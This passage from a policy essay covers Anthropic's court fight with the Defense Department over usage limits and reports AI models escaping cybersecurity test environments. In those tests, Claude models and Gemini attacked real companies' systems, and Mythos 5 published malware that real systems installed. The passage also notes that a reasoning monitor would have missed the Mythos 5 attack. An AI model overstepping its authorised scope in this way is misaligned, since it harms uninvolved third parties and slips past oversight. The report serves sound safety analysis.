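Anthropic's case rests partly on its knowledge of its own product. Amodei told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" surveillance includes practices that legislators never considered. He said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Because the elected government can buy elsewhere, Anthropic's limits don't take away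 its authority.

The reliability argument is easier to accept, because a better model could resolve the objection. But the department can test models too, and how many errors to tolerate in war is partly a political question. The surveillance argument would apply however good Claude became, so it is closer to the kind of decision the government claims for itself. Still, a promise to use AI lawfully gives limited protection when the government, as the customer, writes some of the rules.

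The two sides are closer than their public statements suggest. Both accept that Anthropic may decline a contract and that the department may choose another supplier. They disagree about what else the department may do to a company that declines.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because each procurement law has its own route for appeals. In March the California court temporarily blocked the government's wider ban. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, citing "an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. The courts also reached opposite final rulings.

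| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a 2010 provision on military technology | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
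| Bad intent required | Yes | No |
| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | A dispute over a contract term |
| Result | The court struck down the designation and the wider bans | The department may keep excluding Anthropic |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found almost no support for the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI, so the only support left was its statement that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin stressed that the department could still buy from whomever it liked.

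The appeals court split 2–1. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive didn't matter. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it.

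This is hard to reconcile with the California court's finding that Anthropic could neither enforce its usage policy by technical means nor change a model once the department had it. Both findings could be right if they refer to different times. Anthropic can't alter a model already on the department's computers, but it could train new restrictions into the next version. The department tests each version before using it and would probably notice an outright refusal, but it could more easily miss one that appeared only in a rare battlefield situation.

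Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that any contractor would now have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. The National Law Review notes that the majority's reading could cover a software firm simply because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

Together, the rulings keep Claude out of the Defense Department's systems and contract work but remove the wider ban. Axios expected the government to appeal the California decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the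 government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no questions of broad importance. The appeals ruling stands in the meantime.

### The terms that competitors accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract language OpenAI published allows use for all lawful purposes. It bars the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI later added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

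The limits in the weapons clause come from the customer's own policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09. OpenAI says the contract refers to that policy as it stood at signing, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. If a court read the clause differently, the department could weaken them by revising the directive. OpenAI's models do run in the cloud behind its own safety software, an advantage Anthropic lacked. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called such protections "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

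Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, and Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April. Some of these companies' employees disagreed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google staff, who signed in a personal capacity.

### How a large buyer spreads a rule, or stops one

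With one memo, Hegseth required the same clause in all of the Defense Department's AI contracts, which shows how quickly a large buyer can spread a contract term. The June presidential memorandum went further by requiring contracts to bar suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Agencies must also end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with the administration's policy, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

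The department could use the same power to spread a limit. If it bought only targeting software that required a person's approval for each strike, every supplier that wanted its business would have to build in that step. NIST's security rules and ISO 9000 certificates spread partly because buyers required them.

In this case, the buyer used its power to oppose a limit. In the ten-firm game, a firm whose cap also drives away a customer worth 5 points ends up 8 points worse off instead of 3, and a rival without a cap may win that customer. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum also directs agencies to bring in models from multiple vendors. This sensibly protects them from depending on one company, but it makes any single supplier's refusal less effective.

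The damage can reach customers who have nothing to do with weapons. Defence contractors have received requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. The National Law Review finds it unclear whether the ban covers products such as an accounting tool built on Claude that only indirectly supports a military contract. Some firms may stop using Claude entirely to be safe.

Even so, the department failed to make Anthropic drop either limit. The appeals court noted that the company's value had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. In April, while the designations were in dispute, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports cited in the California ruling. A smaller supplier whose product was in less demand would probably have given in.

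The dispute supports the hypothesis that limits spread less easily than formats, but the obstacle was a powerful customer rather than the free-riding that the game predicts. Only the weapons limit concerns what a machine may decide alone, because the surveillance limit restricts the customer even when a person approves each step.

### Security tests that reached real systems

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can attack computers. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, the model has to break into a fictional organisation's system and retrieve hidden information. The companies switch off their usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability, so they depend on the test environment to contain the model.

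On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from such an environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three more incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved environments from Irregular, an outside testing firm, that were connected to the internet by mistake. In August Anthropic found a fourth in transcripts that its first search had missed.

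Other companies had the same problem with the same firm. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a separate incident on 4 August. Meta confirmed the next day that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's system, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). In September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May.

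Anthropic had authorized Claude to attack a fictional target. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access but did not define which systems were in scope. Telling Claude that it had no internet access did not prohibit it from using the internet. The statement turned out to be false, and no written rule barred Claude from attacking real companies.

| Model | What it wrongly assumed | What it did |
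|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that shared the fictional target's name was part of the exercise | Kept attacking in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed |
| Anthropic's internal research model | It was on a replica of the entire internet | Stopped when it realised that its target was real |
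| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic had not yet analysed this case in depth | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort the task |
| Gemini | The real sites belonged to the test | Stopped in all three cases, according to Google |

Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but took its ability to reach the company as a sign that it was allowed to attack. Designers of delegation rules worry about this confusion between capability and permission. When researchers re-ran the scenario with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The early Opus 4.6, by contrast, could not abort a task and so had no way to escalate.

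Mythos 5 is the most troubling case. In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty setup and wrote that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In its September assessment, it withdrew that explanation as too strong because it had relied on what the models wrote. Researchers had since re-run parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, and Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away inconvenient evidence, and to recklessness in pursuing its task. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise.

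Google reached a milder conclusion about Gemini, saying that the model's behaviour wasn't misaligned and that the company didn't need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini did stop, which was clearly better than carrying on, but it had already entered the systems. Anthropic's internal model also stopped, but it usually continued the attack when researchers re-ran that test from earlier points. One good outcome may therefore be partly luck, and Google's explanation would be more convincing if outsiders had examined the runs.

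### Separate fixes and one set of conditions

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and added software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the run and alerts a person. It also wrote conditions for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets them out:

- By default, the environment has no internet access, and testers verify this before each evaluation.
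- Testers have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, before the real runs begin.
- They confirm that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task tends to look elsewhere.
- Each prompt defines the permitted targets and actions, and phrases boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet").
- A monitor follows the run and ends it if the model leaves the scope.

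The fourth condition addresses the gap in the original instructions. It matters even when the network is set up correctly. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions.

Irregular fixed the faults on its side and promised a white paper on containment. Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said Google had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Meta opened an investigation and promised a full account.

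The closest official text to a shared testing rule is a voluntary federal framework for testing advanced models' cybersecurity abilities. The White House invited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to discuss it in early August, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*. The government had completed the framework before Meta's disclosure, and it doesn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

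Anthropic's conditions may still spread, because testing firms have several customers. Irregular worked for all four companies, so one kind of mistake affected them all, much as many banks once misjudged risk because they used similar models. If Irregular builds a better environment to satisfy Anthropic, the others will probably get the same one. As the large buyer, Anthropic can refuse to share unreleased models with a tester that rejects its terms, but it has no such power over tests that competitors run themselves.

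Not all the new safeguards are dependable either. Anthropic checked whether its current monitors would have caught its three original incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen performed well, but one that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's conclusion that everything was simulated.
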